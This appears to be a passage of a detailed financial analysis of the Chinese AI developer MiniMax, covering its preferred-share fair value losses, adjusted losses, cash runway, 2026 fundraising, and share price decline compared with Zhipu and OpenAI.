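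MiniMax's table in the same note shows the liability's value falling by only $0.6 million if the discount rises by 1%. An extra percentage point of discount should lower the value of a liability this size by about $36 million. The table may instead refer to a 1% change in the discount itself, from 1% to 1.01%, which would lower the value by about $0.4 million.

The choice of price had a large effect on the reported loss. The offer was still open on 31 December, and investors could subscribe until 6 January. *Share Capital*, a chapter of MiniMax's prospectus, gives the number of preferred shares as 171.4 million. If MiniMax had valued them at the bottom of the price range, the liability would have been about $300 million lower and the net loss would have been about $1.57 billion, with no change in the business itself.

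Of the fourth-quarter increase in the liability, $1.0 billion came from the rise in the price per share from the $15.14 that investors paid in August to $20.99. The other roughly $270 million came from older preferred shares rising to the value of the newest ones as their different rights lost importance. If every preferred share had been worth $15.14 in September, the liability would have been about $2.6 billion, not $2.3 billion.

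### From the net loss to the adjusted loss

MiniMax excluded the same three items in the draft prospectus, the annual report and the interim results, so its adjusted figures are comparable over time.

| $ million | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Net loss | 465.2 | 1,871.6 | 402.2 | 358.0 |
| Fair value loss on financial liabilities | −214.2 | −1,589.9 | −253.9 | −31.0 |
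| Share-based pay | −6.8 | −24.0 | −6.6 | −28.2 |
| Listing expenses | – | −6.9 | −2.9 | −5.7 |
| Adjusted net loss | 244.2 | 250.9 | 138.7 | 293.0 |

There is a strong case for leaving out the fair value loss. It took no cash, and MiniMax adds the full amount back to its annual loss in its cash flow statement to calculate the cash it used. The fair value loss is also a poor measure of whether the company's products make money. MiniMax would have reported a smaller loss if investors had become less enthusiastic about AI in December 2025.

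Listing expenses are also reasonable to exclude, since a company normally lists only once, although they did cost real money.

#### Share-based pay

Leaving out share-based pay is harder to justify. MiniMax does not pay cash for its employees' options, but without them it would probably have to offer higher salaries. The other shareholders bear the cost because their share of the company shrinks.

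At the end of 2025, employees held options over 20.9 million shares, equal to 7.5% of the shares that existed before the listing. At the offer price, those options were worth about $430 million after subtracting what employees must pay to exercise them. Employees had not yet earned many of them. The $24.0 million expense for 2025 is much lower because it covers only part of the period over which employees earn the options and uses earlier, lower valuations.

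Excluding share-based pay also makes a bigger difference than it did in 2024, when that pay equaled 3% of the adjusted net loss. It equaled almost 10% in both 2025 and the first half of 2026.

#### Income from spare cash

The $251 million adjusted loss excludes fair value losses on MiniMax's financial liabilities but includes fair value gains on its financial assets. In 2025 the company had $27.3 million of gains on bank investment products, $9.4 million of interest income, $2.3 million of currency gains and $1.4 million of other items, all of which reduced the adjusted loss.

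The difference makes some sense, because gains on investments turn into cash when the investments mature, while the losses on preferred shares never had to be paid once the company listed. But the investment income came from investors' money that MiniMax had not yet spent. It will shrink if the company runs down its cash, whether or not its products do well.

The table shows the loss under different measures. Every row except the first and third is calculated. "Operating" here means before other income, finance costs and write-downs.

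| $ million | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Net loss | 465.2 | 1,871.6 | 402.2 | 358.0 |
| Net loss before fair value losses | 251.1 | 281.8 | 148.3 | 327.0 |
| Adjusted net loss | 244.2 | 250.9 | 138.7 | 293.0 |
| Adjusted operating loss | 279.8 | 290.5 | 158.8 | 299.3 |
| The same, with share-based pay included | 286.6 | 314.5 | 165.4 | 327.5 |

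The last row is probably the fairest measure of the business. It includes what MiniMax spends on staff, computing and marketing, including pay in shares, and excludes its investments and the value of its preferred shares. By this measure the loss was $314.5 million in 2025, a quarter more than the adjusted loss, and it grew by 10% during the year, while the adjusted loss grew by 3%.

MiniMax warns that other companies may calculate similar measures differently, and that its own should not replace the IFRS figures. A new accounting standard, IFRS 18, should make companies easier to compare from 2027. It will require them to separate operating results from investment income and to describe their own performance measures in a note to the accounts.

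### Negative equity and the conversion

MiniMax's liabilities exceeded its assets by $2,648.2 million at the end of 2025 because they included $3,597.6 million of preferred shares. A company with such a deficit is often close to failure, but without the preferred shares MiniMax had $1,088.4 million of assets and only $139.0 million of liabilities, for a calculated equity of $949.4 million.

The $3.6 billion was also much more than investors could have demanded in cash. The annual report's liquidity note lists contractual payments of $1,721.8 million on the preferred shares. That is about 11% more than the $1,555.9 million investors had paid in total, so redemption would probably have returned their money with a modest gain.

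Even the smaller amount was more than MiniMax's cash balance of $1,050.3 million, so the danger before the listing was real, though limited. MiniMax describes the redemption rights as suspended, not cancelled, which suggests that investors might have regained them if the listing had failed.

The preferred shares had already become ordinary shares by the time the directors signed the accounts on 2 March 2026. The directors concluded that MiniMax had enough money for the next 12 months. Ernst & Young gave an unqualified opinion and singled out only research spending for special attention in the audit. It does not say why it left out the preferred shares, but a valuation so close to a public offer price gave management little room for judgement.

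The preferred shares converted one for one when the offering closed in January, so their value moved from liabilities to equity. The table shows how equity then reached $1,346.7 million at the end of June. MiniMax's interim results give only the opening and closing balances and some of the items between them, so the conversion and listing rows are calculated.

| | $ million |
|---|---:|
| Equity at 31 December 2025 | −2,648.2 |
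| Preferred shares become ordinary shares | +3,628.6 |
| New shares sold in the listing, after costs | +694.1 |
| Net loss for January–June 2026 | −358.0 |
| Share-based pay and other items | +30.2 |
| Equity at 30 June 2026 | 1,346.7 |

The listing figure is what remains after subtracting the other rows, and it is consistent with MiniMax's share sale, which raised about HK$5.5 billion (roughly $711 million) before costs. But most of the improvement in equity came from the conversion, which brought in no money. Total liabilities fell from 343.3% of total assets to 21.5%.

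Even after the conversion, the earlier losses remain in MiniMax's accumulated losses, which stood at $2,684.7 million at the end of 2025. The value of the converted shares offsets them elsewhere in equity, so MiniMax will never report a matching profit.

### Why the two losses moved in opposite directions in 2026

MiniMax's net loss fell by 11.0% to $358.0 million in the first half of 2026, while its adjusted net loss rose by 111.2% to $293.0 million. The fair value loss fell by $222.9 million from a year earlier because the preferred shares existed for only the first few days of January. That drop more than offset increases of $154.3 million in the adjusted loss and $24.4 million in share-based pay and listing expenses. The smaller net loss therefore does not show that the business moved closer to making a profit.

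The net loss could have been far larger. The half-year charge of $31.0 million equals 18 cents per preferred share, raising each share's value from $20.99 to $21.17, or about HK$165. MiniMax therefore seems to have recorded the conversion at the offer price. The shares closed their first day of trading at HK$345, according to Caproasia's *China AI Startup MiniMax Hong Kong IPO Share Price Increased +109%* (2026). If MiniMax had valued the preferred shares at that price before converting them, the charge would have been about $4 billion.

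Loss per share fell even more sharply, from $3.70 in the first half of 2025 to $1.18 a year later. MiniMax divided the earlier loss among 108.7 million ordinary shares, excluding preferred shares. The average rose to 304.5 million a year later because the preferred shares now counted and the company had sold new shares. The full-year 2025 loss of $17.23 per share is also a poor comparison for later years for this reason.

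The adjusted loss gives a more accurate picture of the half-year, but it slightly overstates the deterioration because it includes a $12.3 million fall in other income, which has little to do with MiniMax's products. The adjusted operating loss rose by 89%, or by 98% with share-based pay included. Higher research spending caused most of that increase.

The loss also grew faster than sales over the latest six months. MiniMax's adjusted net loss per dollar of revenue was $4.56 in the first half of 2025, $2.31 in the second half and $2.51 in the first half of 2026. MiniMax's interim results compare only with the previous year, so they don't show the small rise from the second half of 2025.

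The two loss figures should be closer in future because the preferred shares are gone. But the convertible bonds that MiniMax issued in July 2026 could cause a smaller charge of the same kind, depending on how the company accounts for the right to convert them. Its definition of adjusted net loss would exclude that charge as well.

### How news outlets reported the losses

The March articles by Zhu and Yicai gave both losses, but the highlights of MiniMax's press release did not. A reader who saw only one figure could conclude that the loss had quadrupled or that it had barely changed, depending on which figure it was.

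Earlier coverage relied on the net loss. In December 2025, Liu reported a 2024 loss of $465 million and total losses of $1.3 billion over four years, and named fair value losses as one of the causes. Fair value losses made up 58% of the four-year total, calculated from the draft prospectus. Liu also gave the 2023 loss as $1.5 million, but the prospectus figure is $269.2 million.

Liu added that MiniMax expected its loss to grow significantly in 2025, mainly because of research costs. The loss grew by $1,406.4 million, but research accounted for only $63.8 million of the increase, while the larger fair value loss accounted for 98%. The preferred shares had already gained more than $1 billion in value by the end of November, so the draft prospectus showed most of the fair value loss before the year ended.

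MiniMax's highlights for its August results included both a loss that had narrowed and an adjusted loss that had more than doubled, so journalists could report either. The Chinese article *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%* used the 111.2% rise in the adjusted loss in its headline, which was less favourable to the company but more informative for readers.

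## How the losses are financed

Investors have paid for most of MiniMax's losses, first by buying preferred shares and then through the January 2026 listing and a sale of shares and bonds in July. The company used about $282 million of cash in 2025, far less than its net loss of $1.87 billion. It then used about $505 million in the first half of 2026. At that rate, the $1,050.3 million it held at the end of 2025 would have lasted only about a year. (The $282 million and $505 million are calculated below.)

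### Cash burn and the net loss

MiniMax defines *cash burn* as the cash used in its operations plus its capital spending (purchases of equipment and other long-lived assets) and lease payments. In its draft prospectus, it reports cash burn of $260.7 million for 2024 and $211.3 million for January to September 2025, an average of $21.7 million and $23.5 million a month, respectively.

Weiss Ratings' stock data page, *MiniMax Group Inc. MNMXF*, lists an operating cash outflow of $70.3 million and capital spending of $0.4 million for the fourth quarter of 2025. Adding both to the nine-month figure gives about $282 million for the year, excluding fourth-quarter lease payments, which were probably under $1 million.

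The income statement gives a similar figure. Excluding the fair value loss and share-based pay, neither of which used cash, the net loss was $257.7 million. Also excluding the $27.3 million of gains on bank investment products, it was $285.0 million.

MiniMax raised $426.3 million from new preferred shares in 2025, about $144 million more than the business used. That surplus explains most of the $169.7 million rise in the cash balance, and investment income could account for the rest.

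### What the cash balance contains

| $ million | End of 2025 | End of June 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cash and cash equivalents | 507.6 | 930.9 |
| Wealth management products and structured deposits | 508.5 | 347.5 |
| Time deposits | 13.8 | 14.0 |
| Restricted cash | 20.4 | 0.8 |
| Other financial assets | – | 29.6 |
| Total | 1,050.3 | 1,322.8 |

Almost half of the 2025 balance was in wealth management products and structured deposits. MiniMax classed $70.0 million of these as long-term investments, mostly with maturities of 18 to 36 months, so the whole balance might not have been available at short notice. The restricted cash backed bills that a bank had promised to pay on MiniMax's behalf.

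The January listing raised HK$5,293.4 million after costs, or about $680 million at the exchange rate implied by the offer price. The 2025 balance does not include this money because the listing took place after the year ended.

MiniMax originally expected to spend the money from its listing by the end of 2030. By 21 August 2026 it had spent 74%, including all HK$2,646.7 million set aside for computing infrastructure for model research. Most of the remaining money was for hiring and paying research staff, and MiniMax now expects to spend the rest by September 2028.

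### Cash used in the first half of 2026

MiniMax's interim results announcement has no cash flow statement, but its balance sheet and the listing proceeds are enough for an estimate.

| | $ million |
|---|---:|
| Cash balance at 31 December 2025 | 1,050 |
| Listing proceeds after costs | +680 |
| Increase in bank loans | +98 |
| Cash available (calculated) | 1,828 |
| Cash balance at 30 June 2026 | −1,323 |
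| Cash used (calculated) | 505 |

Weiss Ratings has almost the same total, $505.7 million, made up of $318.1 million for operations and $187.6 million of capital spending. (It splits the half-year into two identical quarters, so its quarterly figures say nothing about the trend.)

Operations used about $53 million of cash a month, close to the adjusted net loss of $48.8 million a month. Total cash use was higher than the adjusted loss, at $84 million a month, mostly because of capital spending. Now that MiniMax buys equipment as well as renting it, the adjusted loss is a less reliable measure of how much money the company needs.

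### How long the cash would last

A company's *runway* is how long its cash would last at a constant rate of spending, with no new funding. In the draft prospectus, MiniMax assumed it would use $27.9 million a month, about a fifth more than it had been using. At that rate, its end-2025 balance of $1,050.3 million would have lasted about 38 months.

| Monthly cash use | Runway from end of 2025 | Runway from end of June 2026 |
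|---|---:|---:|
| $23.5 million, average for Jan–Sep 2025 | 45 months | 56 months |
| $27.9 million, assumed in the prospectus | 38 months | 47 months |
| $48.8 million, adjusted loss in first half of 2026 | 22 months | 27 months |
| $84 million, estimated cash use in first half of 2026 | 12 months | 16 months |

The rate of cash use assumed in the prospectus was reasonable given MiniMax's past spending, but it was out of date within months because the actual rate in the first half of 2026 was three times as high. Some of the equipment purchases may not continue at the same pace, which would make the company's cash last longer, but its plans for the money it raised in July suggest that spending will rise further.

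### Prepayments, supplier bills and bank loans

By June, MiniMax had also paid much more in advance and owed much more to suppliers and banks, so its cash balance alone does not fully show its financial position. The figures below come from the balance sheet in its interim results.

| $ million | End of 2025 | End of June 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prepayments, other receivables and other assets | 17.2 | 266.2 |
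| Bills customers had not yet paid | 10.7 | 39.1 |
| Bills MiniMax owed suppliers | 57.7 | 170.1 |
| Bank loans | 35.5 | 133.6 |

#### What the prepayments bought

MiniMax does not say what it paid for in advance, but most of the long-term prepayments were probably for equipment that had not yet arrived, presumably servers and networking hardware. Long-term prepayments and related assets rose from $0.9 million to $100.8 million. Equipment on the balance sheet rose by $73.3 million after $2.3 million of depreciation, so MiniMax must have added about $76 million of equipment. Weiss Ratings' figure for capital spending is $112 million higher than that, and the difference is close to the $99.9 million rise in long-term prepayments.

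MiniMax says in its interim results that it had no significant capital commitments on 30 June. This fits the explanation less well, because a company waiting for a large equipment order would normally still owe part of the price. MiniMax may have paid for the orders almost in full.

The short-term part rose by $149.1 million, to $165.4 million, and is harder to explain. Advance payments for cloud computing are the most likely cause, since computing is MiniMax's largest expense. The short-term part could also include tax refunds due on the company's purchases.

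#### Credit from suppliers and banks

MiniMax's cash balance would have been $112.4 million lower if its unpaid supplier bills had not increased. There is little sign that the company is struggling to pay, which a sharp rise in such bills can indicate. The June total equals about 81 days of spending on outside goods and services, up from about 70 at the end of 2025 (both based on average spending over the previous half-year), and suppliers normally allow 30 to 90 days. Most of the increase therefore seems to come from buying more.

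The bank loans are unsecured, mostly in renminbi, and due within a year. MiniMax says it borrowed for working capital, but does not explain why it needed loans while holding more than $900 million in cash and cash equivalents. Perhaps its mainland subsidiaries needed renminbi while much of the listing money was still in foreign currency. The loans are cheap, as MiniMax's total finance costs for the half-year were $0.6 million. Subtracting the loans from the cash balance leaves $1,189.2 million.

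### The July 2026 share sale and convertible bonds

On 10 July, six months after listing, MiniMax announced two deals to raise HK$16 billion before costs. In one, a placing (a sale of new shares to selected investors), it sold 35.6 million shares at HK$268 each, for HK$9.54 billion. The price was 9.9% below the previous close of HK$297.40 given in Yicai's *MINIMAX：拟发行新股及债券 配售价为每股配售股份268港元* (2026). The discount gave the buyers almost no immediate gain, because the shares closed at HK$268.60 that day (Liu, *MiniMax Sinks for Second Day*, 2026).

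In the other deal, a subsidiary issued HK$6.5 billion of zero-coupon convertible bonds due in 2027, which the parent company guarantees. The bonds pay no interest, but holders can exchange them for MiniMax shares at HK$335 each, 25% above the placing price.

After costs, the two deals raised HK$15,877.0 million, or about $2.03 billion. That is more than the $1.56 billion investors had paid for all of MiniMax's preferred shares before the listing.

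#### How MiniMax plans to use the money

MiniMax plans to spend 80% of the money from its share and convertible bond sale on computing infrastructure and model research, including new AI accelerators (chips designed for AI computation) and high-bandwidth networks, according to Caixin's *Chinese AI Developer MiniMax Raises HK$16 Billion From Equity, Convertible Bond Sale* (2026). Another 10% is for selling its products worldwide and developing its agent software, and the last 10% is for working capital and general purposes.

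By 21 August, MiniMax had spent HK$1,014.8 million (about $129 million) of the July money, of which HK$732.0 million went to infrastructure and research. Spending on these was about $77 million a month, somewhat below the planned $92.6 million, but the first five weeks are too short to suggest a delay.

#### Dilution

When a company issues new shares, each existing share represents a smaller part of the company. The table is based on the ownership figures in MiniMax's *Completion of Placing of 35,600,000 New Class A Shares Under General Mandate*.

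| Share of MiniMax | Before the placing | After the placing | If all the bonds convert |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Yan Junjie | 25.2% | 22.7% | 21.5% |
| Buyers in the placing | – | 10.2% | 9.7% |
| Bondholders | – | – | 5.3% |
| Other shareholders | 74.8% | 67.2% | 63.6% |

Someone who owned 1% of MiniMax before July and bought no more shares would own about 0.90% after the placing and 0.85% if all the bonds convert. Because Yan holds shares with ten votes each, his voting power fell from 71% to a calculated 69%, a much smaller drop than in his ownership.

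The placing also brought cash into the company, so existing shareholders own a smaller share of a better-funded business. Whether they end up better off depends on what MiniMax earns from the computing it buys.

### If the share price stays below HK$335

Bondholders can convert the full HK$6.5 billion into 19.4 million shares, at HK$335 a share. If the shares traded at HK$400, they would be worth HK$7.76 billion, so bondholders would gain by converting, and MiniMax would issue the shares and keep the cash. At HK$268.60, the shares would be worth only HK$5.21 billion, and bondholders would do better to wait for repayment. If the price is still below HK$335 when the bonds fall due, MiniMax will probably have to repay about $829 million.

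The timing could make this difficult, because MiniMax plans to spend most of the July money by the end of 2027, the year the bonds fall due. The next table shows its estimated runway from the end of June 2026, based on about $3.35 billion in cash, including the July proceeds.

| Monthly cash use | If the bonds convert | If MiniMax repays the bonds |
|---|---:|---:|
| $84 million, as in first half of 2026 | 40 months | 30 months |
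| $177 million, with the planned $92.6 million added | 19 months | 14 months |

The second row is a pessimistic case. MiniMax describes the $92.6 million as additional spending, but some of it may replace purchases that the listing money paid for in the first half. If all of it is additional and the bonds do not convert, the cash would run out around the end of August 2027.

Rising sales would help only modestly unless the gross margin improves. At the August ARR of $800 million and the first-half margin of 17.9%, gross profit would be about $12 million a month, only $8 million more than the monthly average in the first half. At a margin of 50%, it would be about $33 million a month.

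MiniMax could also slow its spending, borrow more or replace the bonds with new ones. It has more control over equipment purchases than over the cost of serving existing customers, but cutting those purchases could leave it with less computing power than its competitors.

### Further fundraising

MiniMax soon sought permission to sell more shares. In June, its shareholders had authorised the directors to issue new shares equal to up to 20% of the existing total. Counting the shares reserved for bondholders, the July deals used almost 88% of that allowance. In August the company asked for a new 20% allowance because its next annual meeting was not due until June 2027. Shareholders were due to vote on the request on 15 September.

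The new allowance would cover 69.8 million shares. Selling all of them would raise about HK$18.7 billion ($2.4 billion) at the July placing price and reduce the stake of existing public shareholders from 62.4% to 52.0%. MiniMax said in August that it had no concrete plan to use the allowance and was not negotiating any fundraising. Gram Capital, its independent adviser, supported the request partly because MiniMax was spending the listing money so quickly.

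MiniMax may also be putting some money into other companies. In August, Envision Greenwise (2026) announced that it was raising about HK$1.1 billion to acquire an AI cloud business and that a MiniMax affiliate would take part. Even if the affiliate provided the whole amount, it would be only about 7% of what MiniMax raised in July.

MiniMax had made no further large share sale by the end of October, according to its monthly return to the stock exchange, *截至二零二六年十月三十一日止月份之股份发行人的证券变动月报表* (2026). The number of ordinary one-vote shares had risen by only 3.2 million since the July placing, and bondholders had not converted any of their HK$6.5 billion in bonds.

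## Share price, listing status and comparison with other AI companies

MiniMax's shares closed at HK$821 on 3 March 2026, the day after the company published its 2025 results. That price valued MiniMax at about $33 billion, more than 400 times its 2025 revenue. By 4 December the shares were at about HK$155, slightly below the HK$165 offer price, even though revenue had nearly quadrupled in the first half of the year.

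### The response in March

MiniMax's 2025 revenue of $79.0 million was 11% above analysts' average forecast of $71.4 million given in CnTechPost's *MiniMax reports 159% revenue surge in 1st post-IPO earnings*. The shares rose by as much as 21% the morning after the results and closed 9.1% higher, at about five times the offer price, according to Yicai.

The forecast was not demanding. MiniMax's draft prospectus had already shown revenue of $53.4 million for January to September, so the forecast left only $18.0 million for the fourth quarter. That was barely more than the average for the first three quarters, $17.8 million, at a company whose sales were growing fast. MiniMax earned $25.6 million in the quarter, 42% more than the forecast implied. (All the quarterly figures are calculated.)

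MiniMax had 313.6 million shares in mid-March, so a price of HK$821 gives a market value of about HK$257 billion. At the previous day's lower price, the company was already approaching the value of JD.com and Kuaishou, two large Chinese internet companies, according to CnTechPost.

### How much growth investors needed

For someone who bought at HK$821 to earn 10% a year over five years, MiniMax would have to be worth $53 billion at the end of that period, assuming it issued no more shares. If its market value were then ten times its annual revenue, it would need revenue of $5.3 billion. That is 67 times the 2025 figure and would require growth of 132% a year.

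The result depends on the final ratio of market value to revenue and on how long the investor is willing to wait. The table shows the annual revenue growth needed in each case.

| Final market value ÷ revenue | Over five years (calculated) | Over ten years (calculated) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 102% | 49% |
| 10 | 132% | 60% |
| 5 | 166% | 71% |

MiniMax's revenue rose 283% in the first half of 2026, faster than any of these rates. But growth usually slows as a company gets larger, and an investor who bought at HK$821 needed it to stay high for years.

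Profit margins would have to rise too. A company worth ten times its revenue that keeps 20% of revenue as profit is worth 50 times its profit, which is already expensive. MiniMax's gross margin in 2025 was 25.4%. A 20% profit margin would have left about 5% of revenue for all its research, marketing and administration, but it spent more than three times its revenue on research alone.

### From Pre-Commercial to Commercial Company

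The 2025 results also changed MiniMax's status on the stock exchange. MiniMax listed under Chapter 18C, which divides specialist technology companies into Commercial Companies, with annual revenue of at least HK$250 million, and Pre-Commercial Companies, which have less. Its 2024 revenue was about HK$239 million at the exchange rate of early 2026. Its 2025 revenue was about HK$619 million.

MiniMax applied for the change after publishing its results, and on 13 March it announced the exchange's approval in *The Stock Exchange’s Approval of the Company as a Commercial Company*. On 18 March the company's short name on the exchange changed from MINIMAX-WP to MINIMAX-W. The "P" had marked it as pre-commercial, and the "W" refers to its shares with extra votes. The threshold for the new status concerns only revenue, so meeting it does not mean that the company is close to making a profit.

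The more practical effect was on *lock-ups*, periods after a listing in which certain shareholders may not sell.

| Shareholders | Share of MiniMax, March 2026 | Lock-up ends |
|---|---:|---|
| Yan Junjie, Yun Yeyi and two other executive directors | 29.2% (calculated) | 8 January 2027 |
| miHoYo and an affiliate | 5.7% | 8 July 2026 |
| Two IDG investment companies | 2.5% | 8 July 2026 |

These dates are 12 months after the listing for the executives and six months after it for the investors. Chapter 18C normally sets lock-ups of 24 and 12 months for a Pre-Commercial Company, so the change halved both periods. The longer lock-ups would have ended in January 2028 for the executives and January 2027 for the investors, though MiniMax's announcement gives only the new dates. miHoYo and IDG had also voluntarily promised not to sell for a time, so they may not have been free to sell in July.

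At HK$155 a share, the executives' shares and options locked up until January 2027 would be worth about HK$14 billion before the cost of exercising the options. The executives can sell when the lock-up ends, but they may not. Yan, the founder, has a particular reason not to sell, since most of his power over the company comes from shares with ten votes each.

### The fall in the share price

The shares peaked at HK$1,330 on 18 March and first fell below the offer price on 22 October, according to Caixin's *MiniMax港股破发 市场为何重估AI模型公司？* (2026). They closed at a record low of HK$87.40 on 25 November, according to Securities Times' *MiniMax股价冲高回落，新一代大模型M4完成国产芯片推理部署*.

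The table also uses the June price from Stock Analysis' data page *MiniMax Group Earnings Call Transcripts* and the August price from Yicai's *MiniMax’s Shares Rise After Chinese AI Firm Narrows Loss, Grows Revenue* (2026). The last column divides market value by MiniMax's latest reported 12-month revenue, which was $79.0 million until late August and $165.2 million after that.

| Date in 2026 | Share price, HK$ | Market value, $ billion (calculated) | Market value ÷ revenue (calculated) |
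|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 March | 821 | 32.9 | 415 |
| 18 March, peak | 1,330 | 53.3 | 675 |
| 1 June | 708 | 28.3 | 360 |
| 18 June | 497.60 | 19.9 | 250 |
| 27 August, midday | 314 | 14.0 | 85 |
| 22 October | 160.70 | 7.2 | 44 |
| 25 November, record low | 87.40 | 3.9 | 24 |
| 4 December | about 155 | 7.0 | 42 |

The December price is an estimate. *MiniMax Shares Soar 42% as Its M4 Model Runs on Huawei Chips* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Dow Jones report that the shares were up 36% at HK$180.20 during the day, which implies a previous close of about HK$132.50. Yicai's *港股收盘丨恒指跌1.17% MINIMAX-W收涨超17%* (2026) reports that they finished the day up just over 17%.

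A buyer at HK$155 needs much less growth than a buyer in March did. Assuming the same 10% return and a final value of ten times revenue, sales would have to grow about 47% a year for five years from their level in the latest 12 months.

At the November low, cash made up much of MiniMax's market value. The company had about $2.4 billion at the end of June, net of bonds and bank loans and counting the proceeds of its July share and bond sale. It had probably spent between $0.4 billion and $0.9 billion of that by late November, at the monthly rates used to estimate how long its cash would last. Investors were therefore valuing the business, apart from its cash, at roughly $2.0 billion to $2.4 billion.

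The lower share price also makes it harder to raise money. The new shares that MiniMax sought permission to issue in August would bring in HK$10.8 billion at HK$155 a share, 42% less than at the July placing price. The share price would have to more than double before convertible bondholders gained by taking shares instead of repayment.

### Possible reasons for the fall

The first part of the fall, from HK$1,330 in March to about HK$840 at the end of May, is the hardest to explain. MiniMax's published results had not changed, and the lower price was still above the close on 3 March.

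The shares then fell almost 16% on 1 June. Yicai's *MiniMax Plunges as Chinese ‘AI Tiger’ Readies Secondary Listing in Shanghai* linked the drop to MiniMax's announcement the day before that it was preparing to sell shares in Shanghai as well. Selling new shares at the market price brings in cash equal to their value, so the sale should not by itself reduce the value of existing shares by 16%. M3 also went on sale on 1 June, at its original, higher price. The two announcements were too close together to tell from the share price which mattered more.

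The shares fell sharply again when MiniMax halved that price, according to iFeng's *MiniMax股价跌破IPO发行价，回吐自1月上市以来全部涨幅* (2026). They closed at HK$443 on 17 June, 37% below their price on the day M3 came out. Investors may have taken the reversal as a sign that customers would not pay more for a better model.

The price fell by another 40% between 18 June and 9 July, the day before MiniMax announced the placing. The lock-ups for miHoYo and IDG ended on 8 July, and Securities Times names the release of locked-up shares as one cause of the longer decline, but does not say who sold. Alibaba probably didn't sell, because its stake fell only from about 12.6% to 11.4%, and dilution from the new shares issued in July would alone explain roughly that drop.

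MiniMax's shares rose by as much as 22.8% during the day on 6 August, when the company joined Stock Connect, a scheme that lets mainland investors buy Hong Kong shares, Caixin reported. They also rose after the half-year results later that month.

Caixin attributes the fall below the offer price in October to a long gap without a highly capable new model and to falling technology shares worldwide. iFeng adds cheaper models from Chinese rivals, price cuts by OpenAI and Anthropic, high costs and slow commercialization. Slow commercialization is hard to reconcile with revenue growth of 283%, but it fits the drop in gross margin.

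MiniMax released a smaller model, M3.1 Flash, on 19 October. iFeng says it failed to impress investors, but Now Finance's *【AI泡沫快爆？】MiniMax「人踩人」急瀉逾7% 插穿招股價* reports that large brokers liked it and thought it would help MiniMax earn money sooner. Both reports can be true, since the whole Hong Kong market was falling that week.

The shares fell most steeply in November, including a 13.8% drop on the 25th. Securities Times lists larger losses, stronger competition and pressure on the supply of computing power among the causes of the decline since June. Faisal reports that new US rules further limiting Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips took effect on 19 November. Those rules could have added to the pressure, but the shares had already dropped 20.5% in the three trading days to 18 November. Mainland investors bought a net HK$596 million of the shares through Stock Connect over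 those three days, so the net selling came from other investors.

#### The M4 rebound

The release of M4, MiniMax's largest model, on the evening of 3 December was the event most clearly linked to the share price. The shares had already closed 19% higher that day as demonstrations of the model spread online, according to Faisal. They rose by nearly 48% the next morning before giving up most of the gain.

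M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters and uses 66 billion for each token. MiniMax has adapted it to run on chips from Huawei and Alibaba, which could make the company less dependent on US chips. Securities Times cites tests by SemiAnalysis in which one Huawei chip running M4 produced roughly three times as many tokens per second as a more powerful Nvidia chip running Kimi K3.1, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Because the models differ as well as the chips, the tests can't show how much of the gap is due to the chips. They do suggest that M4 is cheap to run for its size, which would help MiniMax's gross margin if prices don't fall.

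### Zhipu and OpenAI

Zhipu, another Chinese model developer, listed in Hong Kong the day before MiniMax. Its shares rose 13% on their first day, compared with 109% for MiniMax, according to The Decoder's *Minimax stock doubles on Hong Kong debut*. Caixin says investors preferred MiniMax after the listings because it earned more abroad than Zhipu.

That preference did not last. The table compares the two companies using figures from Caixin and Liu. Zhipu's October market value is calculated from its value at the peak.

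| | MiniMax | Zhipu |
|---|---:|---:|
| Highest price | HK$1,330 | HK$2,980 |
| Date of highest price | 18 March | 22 June |
| Close on 22 October | HK$160.70 | HK$460.80 |
| Fall from highest price | 88% | 85% |
| Market value on 22 October | HK$57 billion | about HK$206 billion |

Zhipu's shares peaked on 22 June, when MiniMax's had already lost more than 60% of their peak value. A general loss of interest in Chinese model developers therefore can't explain the first three months of MiniMax's decline. Something specific to MiniMax, or how high its share price had climbed in March, must have mattered more.

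The two companies' shares fell together from late June. Zhipu's lost 85% in the four months to 22 October and MiniMax's lost 68%, including falls of 7.1% and 6.5% on the last day. Shared causes, such as the price war between AI developers and the drop in technology shares, probably explain much more of the price movements in this period than in the earlier one. The gap in market value is not evidence that Zhipu has the better business. A fair test would compare the two companies' revenue, gross margins and losses over the same months.

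MiniMax is much smaller than the leading US developers. Mo and Goh reported for Reuters in March that OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025. MiniMax's closest equivalent, its fourth-quarter revenue multiplied by four, is $102 million, about 0.5% of OpenAI's figure. The comparison is approximate because OpenAI may calculate its figure differently.

### Growth or losses

Yan told analysts on the March results call that AI was "not currently a zero-sum market", because each year's new demand was far larger than all existing sales. If he is right, MiniMax could grow quickly without taking customers from larger companies. The first-half results and the jump in ARR to over $800 million by August support this view. Investors who agree could also point to a note, cited by Faisal, in which the investment bank Jefferies ranks M4 among the top Chinese models with Moonshot's Kimi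 K3.1 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max.

The opposing view is that the growth costs too much. Securities Times' *上市涨幅归“0”，MINIMAX，自高点大跌88%* (2026) describes fast sales growth in an industry that is still spending heavily, with profits a long way off. The strongest evidence for this view is the first-half gross margin, which fell well short of Morgan Stanley's forecast. Price cuts by richer rivals could keep the margin low even if MiniMax's models become cheaper to run.

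The two sides disagree mostly about that margin. MiniMax's operating expenses in the first half of 2026 were $320 million, excluding share-based pay and listing expenses. The table shows how much the company would have to sell to cover them.

| Gross margin | Sales needed per half-year, $ million (calculated) | Annual rate, $ billion (calculated) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 17.9%, as in January–June 2026 | 1,790 | 3.6 |
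| 30% | 1,070 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 640 | 1.3 |

At a 50% margin, MiniMax would need recurring sales about 60% above the August rate, which looks achievable for a company growing this fast. At a 17.9% margin, it would need about four and a half times the August rate. Both figures assume that research spending stays at its level from the first half of 2026, but MiniMax plans to increase it.
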